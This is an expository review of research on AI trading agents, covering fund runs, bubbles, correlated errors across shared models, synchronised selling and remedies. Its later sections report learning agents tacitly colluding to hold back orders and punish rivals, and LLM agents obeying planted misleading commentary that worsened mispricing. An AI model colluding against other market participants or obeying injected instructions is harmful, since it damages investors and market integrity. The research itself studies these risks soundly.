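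In the herding game, earlier trades matter mainly because they contain information. In an investment fund, other people's decisions can also change what an investor's own share will pay. Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues, in *Ex Machina*, a European Central Bank working paper, studied a fund with 50 investors, each holding one share. Thirty of them can choose whether to leave today and receive 1. To raise that money quickly, the fund has to sell assets worth 1.25, and the investors who stay bear the loss. If W investors leave, each one who stays later receives:

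2s × (50 − 1.25W) / (50 − W)

Here s is the strength of the fund's investments, from 0 to 1. If s is 0.6 and nobody leaves, everyone receives 1.20. If 20 leave, those who stay receive 1.00, the same as those who left. If 29 leave, the thirtieth would receive only 0.79 by staying, so leaving is better. All 30 can therefore end up with 1.00 when they could have had 1.20.

In theory, everyone should leave if s is below 0.5 and stay if it is above about 0.76, whatever they expect others to do. Between those values, expecting either a full run or no run can be self-fulfilling.

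Anand and colleagues gave this choice to two kinds of AI investor. The Q-learning investors started with no knowledge of the rules and learned from 500,000 rounds. The LLM investors were 30 separate copies of DeepSeek R1, which received the payoff formula and had no practice rounds.

When the fund's return was certain, the Q-learning investors coordinated almost perfectly. They all left when s was below about 0.56 and all stayed when it was higher. The researchers then made the return risky, with the fund's investments paying 2 with probability s and nothing otherwise. The average return was still 2s, so an investor who cares only about average profit should make the same choices as before, but the Q-learning investors kept leaving until s reached about 0.85. When s is 0.8, staying pays more on average than leaving, even if every other active investor leaves. The Q-learning investors left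 and received 1.00 each, but would have averaged 1.60 each if they had all stayed.

### How trial and error teaches investors to leave

After each round, these investors multiply their old estimate for the chosen action by 0.9 and add 0.1 times the new payoff. Suppose s is 0.8 and an investor correctly estimates the payoff from staying at 1.60. One default lowers the estimate to 1.44, and five in a row lower it to 0.94. This is less than the 1.00 that leaving always pays, so the investor starts to leave. The chance of five defaults in a row is only about 1 in 3,000, but the investor faces similar situations thousands of times during training.

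An investor who leaves no longer sees what staying would have paid, except in occasional experiments that become rarer as training goes on. If the investor underestimates the payoff from staying, the error can therefore last indefinitely. An overestimate gets corrected because the investor stays and sees the true payoffs. Psychologists and economists call this the hot stove effect, after Mark Twain's remark that a cat burned by a hot stove lid will not sit on a cold one either. Each departure also reduces what the other investors receive for staying, so fewer defaults are enough to make them leave.

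Two further tests support this explanation. In one, investors kept 0.75 instead of nothing after a default, and the average return stayed the same. The level of s at which they stopped leaving fell by about 0.2, and they no longer left when staying was best whatever others did. In the other, with s at 0.8, the investors first learned to stay and then drifted towards leaving. Those that gave new payoffs less weight took longer to leave, and the slowest had barely begun to leave when training ended. Anand and colleagues argue that slow learning only delays the run.

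These runs happen because the investors stop gathering evidence about an action after it has gone badly. Their short reward horizon does not explain the runs. Their discount factor is effectively 0, but a higher one would give them no extra reason to stay, because every round is a separate game.

### Why LLM investors disagreed

The LLM investors all left when the fund was weak enough and all stayed when it was strong enough, as theory predicts. Default risk made almost no difference, because they calculated the average payoff. In the middle range, they made different choices. When s was 0.55, some stayed because they expected the others to choose the outcome that was best for everyone. Others left because they expected the rest to play safe, treated staying and leaving as equally likely, or prepared for the worst case. They differed even though they had identical instructions and the researchers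 had set the model to make its answers as repeatable as possible.

Giving each LLM investor a slightly different private estimate of s, instead of the exact value, solved much of this problem. Each investor assumed that the others would leave if their own estimates fell below some cutoff. The theoretical cutoff, which follows from the same reasoning as in Danielsson and Uthemann's model, is about 0.57, and the investors' choices closely matched it. In one game with s at 0.55, 16 left and 14 stayed because their estimates differed. The Q-learning investors left more often than theory predicts when their estimates were imprecise, but they did not all leave.

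The two kinds of investor had different information as well as different ways of making decisions. The LLM investors knew the payoff formula but had no memory of earlier defaults, whereas the Q-learning investors had to learn the payoffs from experience. An LLM agent that reads notes about its recent losses before each trade could develop its own version of the hot stove effect. Fewer LLM investors chose the equivalent of leaving when the researchers removed every mention of a fund from the prompt and called the choices A and B.

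### Attacking a currency

The same caution can calm a market when joining the crowd is the risky choice. *AI Coordination and Self-fulfilling Financial Crises* (Yang, 2024) simulates Q-learning speculators who decide whether to bet against a currency. The bet succeeds only if enough of them join, and those who join lose money if it fails.

When these speculators had poor information about the economy, they attacked less readily than theory predicts but more readily than people did in similar experiments. They could also learn to attack together with no information about it at all. Yang contrasts this with an experiment by Kim and Palfrey in which people knew the state of the economy but coordinated on a crisis only 12% of the time.

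Yang's speculators attacked more if they learned slowly or experimented for longer. In Anand and colleagues' fund, slow learning delayed the run, and the researchers expect that continued experimenting would help investors correctly judge the value of staying. A change to the learning process that makes one market safer could therefore make another more fragile. Yang also found that the speculators sometimes coordinated their attacks on meaningless signals, much as traders could in Froot and colleagues' model.

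### Chasing rising prices

Agents can also create a bubble by trading with each other, even when they know what an asset is worth. In *Dissecting AI Trading*, Ouyang and Sui (2026) set up markets with 20 copies of the same language model. Each agent started with 100 units of cash and four shares. Per period, cash earned 5% interest and each share paid an average dividend of 0.7. Every share paid out 14 after 20 periods, so its fundamental value was 14 throughout, and the prompt included this figure. Agents could not borrow or sell shares they did not own. In each period, a computer collected their orders and set the single price at which the most shares would trade.

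Prices typically rose above 14 in the early periods and later fell back. The typical gap between price and value depended heavily on the model. It was about 11, or three-quarters of the share's value, for Llama 3.1 70B, about 10 for GPT-4o Mini, about 5 for GPT-4o, about 0.2 for Llama 3.3 70B, and almost zero for DeepSeek V3.

The agents' forecasts relied on recent price changes. Other things being equal, a 10% rise in the latest period increased the return they expected over the next ten periods by about 4 percentage points. During bubbles, they also wrote more often in their plans about buying an overpriced share and selling it to someone else. The speculators in De Long and colleagues' model use the same strategy when they buy early to draw in trend followers.

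Ouyang and Sui then changed the instructions for every agent in a market to encourage or discourage a particular way of thinking. They do not state the units of their results, which appear to be average prices. With normal instructions, the result was 17.0.

| Way of thinking | Encouraged | Discouraged |
|---|---|---|
| Follow price trends instead of fundamentals | 22.3 | 15.4 |
| Buy overpriced shares to resell them | 22.0 | 15.4 |
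| Believe that a new era justifies high prices | 22.5 | 14.9 |
| Expect past price changes to continue | 20.2 | 14.7 |
| Copy other traders | 17.1 | 16.5 |
| Fear losses | 14.1 | 16.8 |

Encouraging any of the first three produced clearly larger bubbles, and discouraging any of the first four produced smaller ones. Telling agents to copy others had no clear effect, but telling them to fear losses almost eliminated the overpricing. A prompt that forbids herding might therefore do little to prevent a bubble, because an agent can push the price up by following the trend without considering who else is buying.

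These bubbles formed without a short reward horizon. Each agent's sole objective, stated in its prompt, was to maximise its wealth at the end of the experiment, when every share would pay 14. An agent can still serve that objective by reselling an overpriced share at a profit.

### Do newer models prevent bubbles?

*Machine Spirits* (Saxena, Pangallo and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models in a simpler market. Six agents forecast the next price in each of 50 periods instead of trading, and earned more for closer forecasts. The current price is their average forecast plus 3, all divided by 1.05. If they all forecast the fundamental value of 60, the price is 60. If they all forecast 100, the price is about 98, so a mistaken forecast is nearly accurate when everyone shares it. In the original experiment with people, five of six groups produced bubbles.

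When all six agents used the same model, four of the 15 models produced a bubble every time, and a fifth model did so in 40% of runs. GPT-5 Mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 3 Flash kept the price at or very close to 60. Some of the weaker models also produced no bubbles, but their forecasts were biased. Saxena and colleagues suggest that bubbles form when a model is capable enough to project a trend but not to work out the fundamental value and stick to it.

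The newer models behaved differently when they traded with other models. In a market with six different models, bubbles formed in about half of 50 runs, although only two of the six produced bubbles when trading solely with copies of themselves. The researchers also placed one newer model at a time in a market with five copies of Qwen3-14B, which always formed bubbles when trading only with its own copies. GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 3 Flash both began by forecasting 60, then switched to following the trend because forecasting 60 earned them little.

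Gemini 3 Flash tried to predict what the other agents would forecast and earned an average of 536 points a period, compared with 388 for the Qwen agents around it. Its presence also made bubbles form and burst faster than in a market of Qwen agents alone. GPT-5 Mini was more cautious, earned only 320 points and made bubbles form more slowly. Better reasoning therefore helped one agent profit from other agents' mistakes but made the market less stable.

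Some of this behaviour may come from training data. Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-5 Mini and several other models recognised the original experiment when the researchers asked about it, although none could give the size of its bubbles.

### Applying the results to real markets

Two models were tested in both Hansen and Lee's Federal Reserve experiment and Ouyang and Sui's market. Claude 3.7 Sonnet never followed the crowd in Hansen and Lee's main tests, but a market of 20 copies of it mispriced a share worth 14 by about 5. Claude 3.5 Sonnet also avoided the crowd, yet mispriced the share by about 4. Hansen and Lee suggest that AI advice could lead to fewer bubbles, but these results show that resistance to copying is not enough to prevent mispricing.

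The payoffs help explain the difference. In Hansen and Lee's game, each agent traded once and then waited for the share's true value, so it could not resell to a more optimistic buyer. Ouyang and Sui's agents could resell in every period. In Saxena and colleagues' market, matching the average forecast was almost the only way to earn anything. To learn how its agent will behave in a crisis, a firm should therefore test it in games with several kinds of payoff, and alongside agents that follow trends or rush to get out.

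None of these experiments included the forced sales that did so much damage in August 2007, or human traders who could profit from the agents' mistakes. The models tested are all older than the flagship models of late 2026. Stronger models will probably be better at working out what an asset is worth, but they may also be better at recognising when ignoring that value is profitable. These games measure how agents respond to each other, so they can miss cases where agents make the same trade independently because they share a model.

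## What happens when many agents share the same model and the same news?

Agents can all sell at once without watching or copying each other. If thousands run on the same language model and read the same headline, they may all misread it in the same way. Researchers call this dependence on one system, or a few very similar ones, an algorithmic monoculture. The damage depends on how similar the agents' mistakes are and on what the agents do once prices start to fall.

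### Why shared errors do not average out

Suppose each of N agents places an order that differs from the ideal one by some error. Each agent's error averages zero over time and has variance s². If one agent buys ten shares too many and another buys ten too few, their errors cancel. The error left in the average order depends on how often this happens.

The variance of a sum is the sum of all the individual variances plus the covariances of all the pairs. The N agents contribute s² each. Counting each pair in both directions, there are N(N − 1) pairs, and if the average correlation between two agents' errors is r, each contributes r × s² on average. To turn the sum into an average we divide it by N, which divides its variance by N²:

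Variance of the average = [N × s² + N(N − 1) × r × s²] / N² = (1 − r) × s² / N + r × s²

As more agents join, (1 − r) × s² / N shrinks towards zero because independent mistakes cancel, but r × s² stays the same because it does not depend on N. For large N, the group's average order is about as accurate as that of 1/r independent agents. If r is 0.1, for example, the average order of a million agents is about as accurate as that of ten independent agents.

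### How similar are language models' mistakes?

Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, estimated this correlation for seven language models. They gave each model 64 trading scenarios that varied in fundamental value, price trend, volatility and analysts' opinions. They ran each scenario five times per model and averaged the orders.

An order can push a share's price towards what the share is worth. If a share costs $100 and is worth $120, buying it helps close the $20 gap. Ross and colleagues used a regression to subtract the part of each model's orders that responded to such gaps, then compared what was left, which included reactions to trends and to analysts' opinions.

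Across the 21 possible pairs of the seven models, these leftovers were more strongly correlated when the two models were more capable. This held whether general ability was measured by MMLU-Pro, a broad exam, or by ratings from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote on chatbots' answers. Pairs from the same company were not significantly more alike than other pairs.

The leftover part of one model's orders had a variance of 0.021. Averaging over more models could not bring the variance below 0.010, which is the r × s² in the formula, so the correlation r is 0.010 / 0.021, or about 0.48. Averaging shrinks only the other 0.011, so for 400 agents the variance of the average is 0.011 / 400 + 0.010, or 0.01003. Since 0.021 / 0.01003 is about 2.1, averaging 400 agents reduces the variance about as much as averaging two independent ones.

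The table shows what this would mean if each agent's order were typically off by ten shares.

| Number of agents | Typical error in the average order, independent agents | Typical error in the average order, correlation of 0.48 | Equivalent number of independent agents at 0.48 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 shares | 10 shares | 1 |
| 2 | 7.1 | 8.6 | 1.4 |
| 10 | 3.2 | 7.3 | 1.9 |
| 400 | 0.5 | 6.9 | 2.1 |

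The combined orders of 400 independent agents would typically be off by 200 shares. With a correlation of 0.48 between agents, they would be off by about 2,760 shares, almost 14 times as many, and would move the price much further.

The link between capability and correlation is less certain than the statistics suggest. A standard significance test treats the 21 pairs as independent, but each model appears in six of them, so one unusual model can affect many of the results. The study includes only two models from each company, which leaves too few same-company pairs to rule out a company effect. Most of the models were small or cheap versions, and none was a flagship of late 2026.

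The figure of 0.48 may also be too high for individual trades, because averaging five answers removes much of the randomness that would make two agents' single decisions differ. Some of the remaining correlation may reflect sensible decisions. Two models that both buy after a favourable analyst report count as correlated even if the analyst is right.

### The same agreement can help or harm prices

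Ross and colleagues next built a simulated market for one share, with LLM agents, a market maker and noise traders who bought and sold at random. The share's value started at 100, rose to 120 a third of the way through and fell to 90 after two-thirds. The LLM agents saw the price and a slightly inaccurate estimate of the value.

When this estimate was the agents' main information, they made the market more accurate because the estimate they shared was correct. The price stayed closer to the value as LLM agents replaced more of the noise traders. In markets with only LLM agents, the average gap between price and value was about 1.3 for Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite, 1.7 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 2.1 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Sonnet was the most capable of the three but reacted most cautiously to mispricing.

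The researchers then added eight comments to every agent's information in every round. All eight claimed that the value estimate was 25–30% too high and told the agents to trade on a lower figure. When the value rose to 120, an agent that believed the comments would think the share was worth about 92 to 96, and might sell at 100 when it should have bought.

With this commentary, the pricing error rose as LLM agents replaced noise traders. In markets with only LLM agents, it was five to seven times the error in a market with only noise traders. The share of orders that pushed the price towards the asset's value was 68% for Gemini 2.0 Flash, 54% for Haiku and 42% for Sonnet. With eight vague comments that pointed in different directions, that share was 100% for all three models.

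This experiment is close to a worst case. The misleading comments were unanimous, reached every agent in every round and included an instruction, so it partly measured obedience. The market had no better-informed trader who could profit by buying the underpriced share. Ross and colleagues ran each version of this test only three times, and the test with sound information five times.

The comparison with noise traders also makes markets without AI look more stable than they are. Noise traders' mistakes are independent because the researchers designed them that way, but human investors read the same newspapers and often use the same risk models, so their mistakes can be correlated. To find out whether AI makes markets more fragile, researchers would need to compare LLM agents' errors with those of the people they replace.

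### Different instructions, different traders

Agents that share a model can still trade against each other. In *Can Large Language Models Trade?*, Lopez-Lira (2025) put eight GPT-4o agents in a simulated market with an order book. Two were told to be optimistic, two to act as market makers and two to speculate, while the other two had no special strategy. The agents followed their instructions even when this lost them money. In further tests, agents told to look for value bought when the share was cheap and sold when it was expensive, while agents told to follow trends gave less weight to its value.

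When trading in a share worth $28 began at $14, the price rose towards $28 within 15 rounds, but when trading began at $56, the price stayed far above $28. The study's design may explain much of this difference. Two agents were told to be optimistic and none to be pessimistic. Agents could not bet on a fall by selling borrowed shares, and they normally started with $1 million in cash but only $280,000 of shares, so they could buy much more than they could sell.

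In a version presented in November 2025, Lopez-Lira let nine agents send each other messages. Two "influencers" called the share a bargain when it cost exactly what it was worth. Four agents told to follow the crowd joined in, and the price rose from $28 to $30.80. The influencers then called the share overvalued and the price fell. By then, two value investors had already sold near the top. This one short example shows that shared messages can coordinate agents, though the instructions given to four of the nine made them easy to coordinate.

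*Academic warns of systemic risk from AI-powered trading* quotes Lopez-Lira describing "very strange, correlated trading behaviour" in strategies that LLMs produce. The 2025 paper does not measure this correlation. It argues, plausibly, that agents with similar models might react alike, but its experiments show more clearly how differently agents can behave when given different instructions.

*LLM Agents Do Not Replicate Human Market Traders* (2025) tested LLM agents in a type of market experiment where people usually create bubbles. The agents mostly kept prices near fundamental value, but their final portfolios varied less in value than people's did, which suggests that they used a narrower range of strategies. If such agents dominated a market, prices could be more accurate on most days, but fewer agents would dissent when most are wrong.

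### Does the danger grow faster than adoption?

*Artificial Intelligence and Systemic Risk* (Meng and Chen, 2026) argues that doubling the number of AI traders would more than double the extra losses in a crash. In the paper's model, AI traders' errors are partly shared, and a wrong price can change a company's actual value. For example, a fall in its share price may lead lenders to charge the company more, which damages its business. AI systems later trained on this data become more pessimistic and sell again.

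Let A be the share of investors who use AI, ρ how much their signals have in common, b how strongly prices affect fundamental value and λ the price impact of trades. The strength of the feedback, c, and the factor M by which it multiplies extreme losses are:

c = A × ρ × b / λ

M = 1 / (1 − c)

Suppose ρ is 0.6, b is 0.28 and λ is 0.5. If 35% of investors use AI, c is about 0.12 and extreme losses are 13% larger than without the feedback. If 70% use it, they are 31% larger. Meng and Chen expect λ to fall as adoption grows, because market makers can partly predict the orders of similar traders. If λ fell to 0.4 at 70% adoption, extreme losses would be 42% larger than without the feedback.

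Meng and Chen estimate that AI makes extreme losses 18–54% larger. This assumes that about 70% of institutions use AI, a figure they infer from how similar investors' portfolios have become. They estimate b from how long prices stay away from a measure of fundamental value, but acknowledge that such gaps can also last because investors are still learning. If b is zero, c is zero too, so shared errors make prices more volatile but do not set off the feedback loop.

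Meng and Chen's treatment of price impact, λ, is hard to accept. A lower price impact normally means a more liquid market, but they treat it as a sign of a thinner one and divide by λ, so a lower λ strengthens the feedback. In the formula for forced sales, price impact multiplies the other terms. If it did so here, a lower λ would slow the growth of risk. Losses could still grow faster than adoption because of the form of M, but not for the extra reason that Meng and Chen emphasise.

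They also argue that a monoculture would be hard to leave, because people who rely on AI lose the skill to judge investments themselves. In their simulation, switching to AI took about eight years and switching back took more than 15. Both figures depend on the assumed rate of skill loss.

### Crowding and synchronised liquidation

Many agents can buy the same share without all wanting to leave the stock market at the same time. Kohli (2026) studied this difference in *Decorrelating the Advice Layer*, using a simulated market where AI agents manage private investors' savings. The agents hold 20 large US stocks, whose underlying returns come from real data for 1990–2022. Each agent combines its model provider's view of the stocks with its client's circumstances. Kohli calls the agents collectively the "agentic wealth layer".

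The agents also follow automatic risk rules, which they check every day. Half sell some shares when recent volatility rises above a target, and 30% halve a client's holdings after a 15% loss. Clients talk to their agents more often after large price moves, which leads to more trades on those days.

Kohli calculates that the agents' views are equivalent to those of about two independent investors, however many clients the agents serve. He assumes that one provider has 80.5% of users, its share of worldwide chatbot use in September 2026, and that 40% of the variation in views comes from clients' circumstances. Because Kohli took the correlation between different companies' models from Ross and colleagues, the calculation does not independently confirm their result.

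These similar views caused crowding in individual stocks but not falls in the whole market. If every agent prefers banks to airlines, they buy one and sell the other, so bank shares rise, airline shares fall and the market average hardly moves. For the whole market to fall, agents have to move out of shares altogether. The risk rules make many of them do so at the same time, which Kohli calls synchronised liquidation.

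Kohli measured the risk by how far the agents' own trades pushed the market down in the worst 1% of five-day periods. The fall was at least 0.6% when agents managed 1% of the market's value, 1.4% when they managed 5% and 2.2% when they managed 15%. A 15-fold increase in adoption raised the risk only about 3.5 times. In Meng and Chen's model, by contrast, risk grows faster than adoption. Kohli assumes that each extra sale moves the price less than the one before, and leaves out any effect of prices on fundamental value. Researchers would have to measure both effects in real markets to settle the disagreement.

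Kohli also simulated a conventional robo-adviser that had the same expectations of future returns but reviewed each client only once every 21 trading days, on dates staggered across clients. The AI agents caused falls 1.5 to 1.9 times as large as the robo-adviser did. Since their expectations were the same, the difference came from the AI agents acting faster and more simultaneously, not from a shorter reward horizon.

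The danger was greatest in sudden crashes. When Kohli replayed the stock returns of 2020 with agents managing 10% of the market, the crash was 8.6 percentage points deeper. In a replay of the slower crisis of 2008, the fall was 1.5 percentage points shallower, because the agents sold early and had started to buy again before the bottom.

### Which remedies worked in the simulation?

Kohli tested several remedies with agents managing 5% of the market. The table shows how each changed the market-wide falls that the agents caused.

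| Remedy | Change in market-wide falls |
|---|---|
| Ten equally large model providers | No clear change |
| Clients' circumstances account for 80% of the variation in views, not 40% | +6% |
| Strong random noise added to each agent's views | +12% |
| Each trade spread over five days | −24% |
| A cap on agents' trading when their combined orders are large | −27% to −59%, depending on the cap |
| Different risk rules for different clients | −52% |
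| Trades over five days, different risk rules and a cap | −63% |

The combined remedy had no measurable cost for clients, but adding noise made agents trade so much that it cost clients the equivalent of up to 2.3% a year. Varying the rules worked best when agents sold because of volatility, since fewer of them reacted to the same reading, while spreading out trades worked best when they sold because of losses.

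Having more providers did help when one provider's model made a mistake about the whole market. Kohli made agents too pessimistic for five days, as a false news source might. The market fell by 1.05% when the mistake affected only a dominant provider, used by about 80% of agents, and by 0.19% when it affected only one of ten equal providers. When every provider received the same false news, the market fell by more than 1.2%, whether there were ten equal providers or one dominant one.

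The finding that provider diversity has no effect on market-wide selling therefore depends on what models disagree about. In normal conditions, Kohli's agents mainly disagree about which stocks are better. If real models' shared mistakes are more often about whether to own shares at all, provider concentration would affect market-wide selling more than it does in the table.

Kohli's agents follow mathematical rules and do not use language models, although how closely their views agree is based on estimates of how similar real models are. The simulation has no professional traders who could buy when the agents sell, or sell ahead of them. It also leaves out margin calls, which could make the falls much worse, because the agents don't borrow. 5% of the stock market is vastly more than the approximately $100 million that agents managed at Robinhood in July.

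### Can private data and mandates keep agents apart?

A monoculture is less worrying if agents agree because they have all read a company's accounts correctly, since making them disagree would only make prices less accurate. Agents that share a model may also trade differently because their owners give them different data, instructions and limits. For example, a pension fund's agent may have to buy bonds on a day when a market maker's agent needs to sell them.

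Under Kohli's formula, the agents count as two independent investors when private information about clients' circumstances accounts for 40% of the variation in views, and as six when it accounts for 80%. That would be a large improvement, but six is still very few for a system with millions of clients.

Private information helps only if agents use it. The models in Hansen and Lee's experiment relied mainly on their own signals, which is encouraging, but a short reward horizon could weaken that reliance. One client may be saving for a house and another for retirement, but if both agents optimise for tomorrow's profit, they have reason to look for the same signals in the same news. Froot and colleagues found this pattern in their economic model of short-horizon traders, even though those traders did not share an AI model.

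Mandates can also make agents act more alike in a crisis. Two funds may own different shares and have different goals, yet both may have to sell when volatility passes the same limit. In Kohli's simulation, these shared limits harmed the market as a whole more than the shared model did.

### What has happened in real trading?

The simulations show how a monoculture could cause trouble, but not how likely that is. Xia and colleagues call simultaneous selling by similar agents "mechanistically plausible" and recommend using simulations to generate hypotheses.

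The most direct evidence comes from the 21-day contest that Barton and colleagues ran with real cryptocurrency in February and March 2026. All the agents used the same model, Qwen3-235B, and traded 12 memecoins, which are tokens with little or no value beyond their popularity. On 1 March, 1,544 of the 3,454 active agents bought the same token within one hour. The average overlap between two agents' portfolios rose from 30% to 47% during the contest.

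Barton and colleagues also counted 3,878 "sell cascades", in which at least ten agents sold within ten minutes. Ten sales is a low threshold, because agents made about 100 transactions every ten minutes on average. The organisers regularly removed the weakest token from the contest, which may explain the rise in portfolio overlap, since agents had fewer tokens to choose from. The agents were also rarely all on the same side, as 93% of trades took place in five-minute periods with both buying and selling.

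On the researchers' later futures platform, owners' settings made agents with the same model behave differently. In July, 86 of 91 active agents used the same model, but those with higher risk settings used more leverage. When an owner asked for a specific level of leverage, the agent usually stayed close to it.

The platform's display made the agents' choices more alike. Of about 100 assets, it showed them nine that had risen, fallen or traded the most. Agents opened 47% of their positions in those nine, compared with 9% if they had chosen at random. They were 1.75 times as likely to pick the third-biggest riser, which was on the list, as the fourth, which was not. Giving the agents different models would not necessarily have made their choices more varied, because every agent would still have seen the same list.

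For traditional markets, the evidence is much less direct. Meng and Chen used large US investment managers' quarterly reports of their shareholdings to measure how similar their portfolios were. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average similarity between two managers' portfolios rose from 0.089 in 2013–2016 to 0.100 between late 2016 and 2022, and reached 0.131 during the pandemic in mid-2020. Mentions of AI in company filings rose over the same years, but so did the popularity of index funds and the size of the largest technology companies. Meng and Chen try to separate these causes, and call their results suggestive. Their main comparison ends in 2022, before LLM agents were in common use, and quarterly reports cannot show whether managers sold in the same minute.

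Changing the model could make agents more or less synchronised even if their owners' settings stayed the same. When Barton and colleagues gave models the same recorded situation three times and required a trade each time, two Qwen3.7 models changed which asset they traded, or whether they bought or sold, in 90–95% of situations. Claude Fable 5 did so in 35%. These changes had no measurable effect on the quality of the trades. Claude Fable 5 also cost far more to run than one of the Qwen models, so owners have a financial reason to choose that Qwen model. But if they switched to Claude Fable 5, thousands of copies would be more likely to place the same order at the same time.

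## Would agents with longer horizons make markets safer?

Traders with short horizons may all study the same news, borrow up to their limits and avoid betting against pricing errors that take months to correct. Giving AI trading agents a longer reward horizon might reduce these problems, but an agent that values future profits also has a reason to cooperate with its rivals. In simulations, such agents have learned to keep information out of prices and to create bubbles together.

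### Why informed traders gain by holding back

*AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (Dou, Goldstein and Ji, 2025) simulates a market with four kinds of participant. Informed speculators know exactly what an asset will pay. Noise traders buy and sell at random. Information-insensitive investors ignore the news and buy more when the price is below the asset's usual value, as a pension fund might when insurance against a fall in share prices gets cheaper. A market maker sees the combined orders of the speculators and noise traders, but not who placed them. It sets the price to limit both its own holdings and the gap between price and value. In each period the participants trade a new asset, such as an option about to expire, and its value becomes public at the end of the period.

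Suppose such a contract usually pays $100, but two speculators learn that today's will pay $112. Every 1,000 contracts they buy raises the price by $1.

| | Contracts each speculator buys | Price | Profit for each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both compete | 4,000 | $108 | $16,000 |
| Both hold back, as a cartel would | 3,000 | $106 | $18,000 |
| One holds back and the other takes advantage | 3,000 and 4,500 | $107.50 | $13,500 and $20,250 |

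When two agents compete, neither can gain by changing only its own order. If they form a cartel to limit competition between them, they make more money because their smaller orders move the price less. But the price also reveals less about the contract's true value, because it moves only halfway towards that value instead of two-thirds of the way.

An agent with a discount factor of 0 would never hold back in this market, because a larger order always earns more today. A more patient agent has to consider how its rival will respond. Cheating on the cartel earns an extra $2,250 at once, but if the other speculator then competes forever, cheating costs the agent $2,000 in every later period. A discount factor of g gives those later periods a total weight of g/(1 − g), so holding back pays if 2,000 × g/(1 − g) is more than 2,250, or when g is above about 0.53.

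But the speculators can't see each other's orders, only the price, which noise traders also move. In 1984 Edward Green and Robert Porter showed that such rivals can still sustain a cartel by using a price trigger. They hold back until the price moves suspiciously far, compete for a while as punishment, and then hold back again. Noise will sometimes set off a punishment when nobody has cheated, and if there is too much noise, the rivals can't infer enough about cheating from the price for the scheme to work.

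### How the agents learned to punish each other

Dou and colleagues replaced the speculators with two Q-learning agents that could not communicate. Each agent had a discount factor of 0.95 and chose from 15 order sizes. Its inputs were the current contract's value and the previous contract's price and value. The researchers rounded these inputs to give 3,100 possible situations, so each agent's table had 46,500 entries. They ran 1,000 simulations for each type of market.

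With little noise trading, the agents earned about 10% more than they would have by competing, or roughly three-quarters of the extra profit a perfect cartel would make. In the example above, each agent would earn $17,500 and the price would be about $107. Almost all the agents' profit came from the information-insensitive investors.

To see what sustained these profits, the researchers forced one trained agent to place a larger order than usual for a single period. It earned more in that period and its rival earned less. In the next period, both agents traded aggressively and earned less than usual.

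A burst of noise trading could also set off a punishment. The agents ignored extra orders equal to 0.25% of an agent's usual order. Extra orders of 2.5%, 11.5% and 15% all led to about the same amount of aggressive trading in the next period, and less in the period after that. As expected of a price trigger, the response depended on whether the price crossed a threshold, not how far it went beyond it. The extra profit disappeared when the agents could not see the previous price.

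The agents learn this without reasoning about each other. Early in training, they place orders at random. Large orders do better on average against a random rival, so each agent comes to prefer them in every situation. As the agents experiment less, both trade aggressively nearly all the time. Prices move a lot, profits are low, and the agents' tables end up with low values for any situation that follows a large price move.

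Sometimes both agents happen to place small orders, so the next period begins after a modest price move. At first they go back to large orders. But these lead back to the low-profit situation, so the agents' estimate for large orders falls with each try. Their estimate for small orders hardly changes, because they rarely place any. Eventually the estimate for small orders is the higher one, and both agents switch to them. Profits rise, which reinforces the switch. But after a large price move, large orders still have the highest estimate, which produces the punishment.

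This process depends on the discount factor, g, because an agent with a g of 0 would never learn that a large order today leads to low profits tomorrow.

### When noise makes agents too cautious

In markets with a lot of noise trading, the agents also earned more than they would have by competing, but for a different reason. They had learned to avoid large orders after some turned out badly by chance.

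Suppose one speculator in the example buys 4,000 contracts, and the other is choosing between 3,000 and 4,000. The larger order earns $16,000 on average and the smaller one $15,000. If noise traders happen to buy 10,000 contracts in the same period, the price rises by another $10. The larger order then loses $24,000 and the smaller one $15,000. An agent that has just lost $24,000 may stop placing the larger order and so never discover that the loss was unusual.

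Dou and colleagues call this over-pruning because the agents discard aggressive strategies too early. It closely resembles the hot stove effect that led investors in Anand and colleagues' study to leave a sound fund. When Dou and colleagues forced one agent in a noisy market to place a larger order, that agent profited at its rival's expense, but neither agent traded differently afterwards, so the threat of punishment was not what kept their orders small.

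The agents made about the same average profit in the low-noise and high-noise markets, at 54 units per agent, compared with about 49 under competition, but the losses were split differently. With little noise, information-insensitive investors lost about 108 units and noise traders roughly broke even. With a lot of noise, the investors lost 88 units and the noise traders lost 20. At intermediate noise levels, where neither mechanism worked well, the agents' extra profits were smaller.

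Market-making algorithms may also become too cautious. In *Algorithmic Pricing and Liquidity in Securities Markets*, Jean-Edouard Colliard, Thierry Foucault and Stefano Lovo studied Q-learning market makers whose customers may know more than they do. If two market makers both offer to sell a share for $100.10 when $100.04 would cover their expected losses to better-informed customers, either could win more business by asking $100.09, so competition should push the price down to about $100.04. In the simulations, however, the algorithms did not undercut each other, which left other investors with a wider spread and higher trading costs. In slides, Yang (2025), who also ran the currency-attack simulations, treats this as another case of Q-learners preferring safe choices when payoffs are noisy.

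Brown (2025), in *Wharton’s Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, objects to calling any of this collusion, because collusion means a secret agreement and Dou and colleagues themselves say there was no agreement, communication or intent. They define collusion by its results. Traders must earn more than they would by competing, and each must be able to gain in the short run by deviating at the others' expense. Brown's objection is most persuasive for noisy markets, where the agents do not respond to each other and "shared caution" would be a better description. But the behaviour makes prices less informative whether or not it counts as collusion.

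### What happened when the agents became more patient

Dou and colleagues repeated the experiment with discount factors from 0.05 to 0.95, which correspond to effective horizons of about one to 20 periods. This is the most direct test so far of how longer horizons affect a market of learning traders.

| As the discount factor rises | Little noise trading | A lot of noise trading |
|---|---|---|
| Agents' profits | Rise | Little change |
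| Information in prices | Falls | Little change |
| Liquidity | Falls | Little change |
| Gap between price and value | Widens | Little change |

In the low-noise market, agents with longer horizons earned more but made the market work less well. Goldstein describes the competitive outcome as one where speculators maximise their immediate profit from what they know. They trade aggressively, which hurts one another but puts more of their information into the price. Agents with longer horizons give up some of that immediate profit because they have learned that larger orders lead to punishment.

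But short horizons do not always prevent the problem. In the high-noise market, agents with a discount factor of 0.05 were about as overcautious as those with 0.95, because over-pruning comes from how they learn. The learning rate mattered much more than the discount factor. When it was close to zero, one unlucky loss hardly changed an agent's estimates, and most of the extra profit disappeared.

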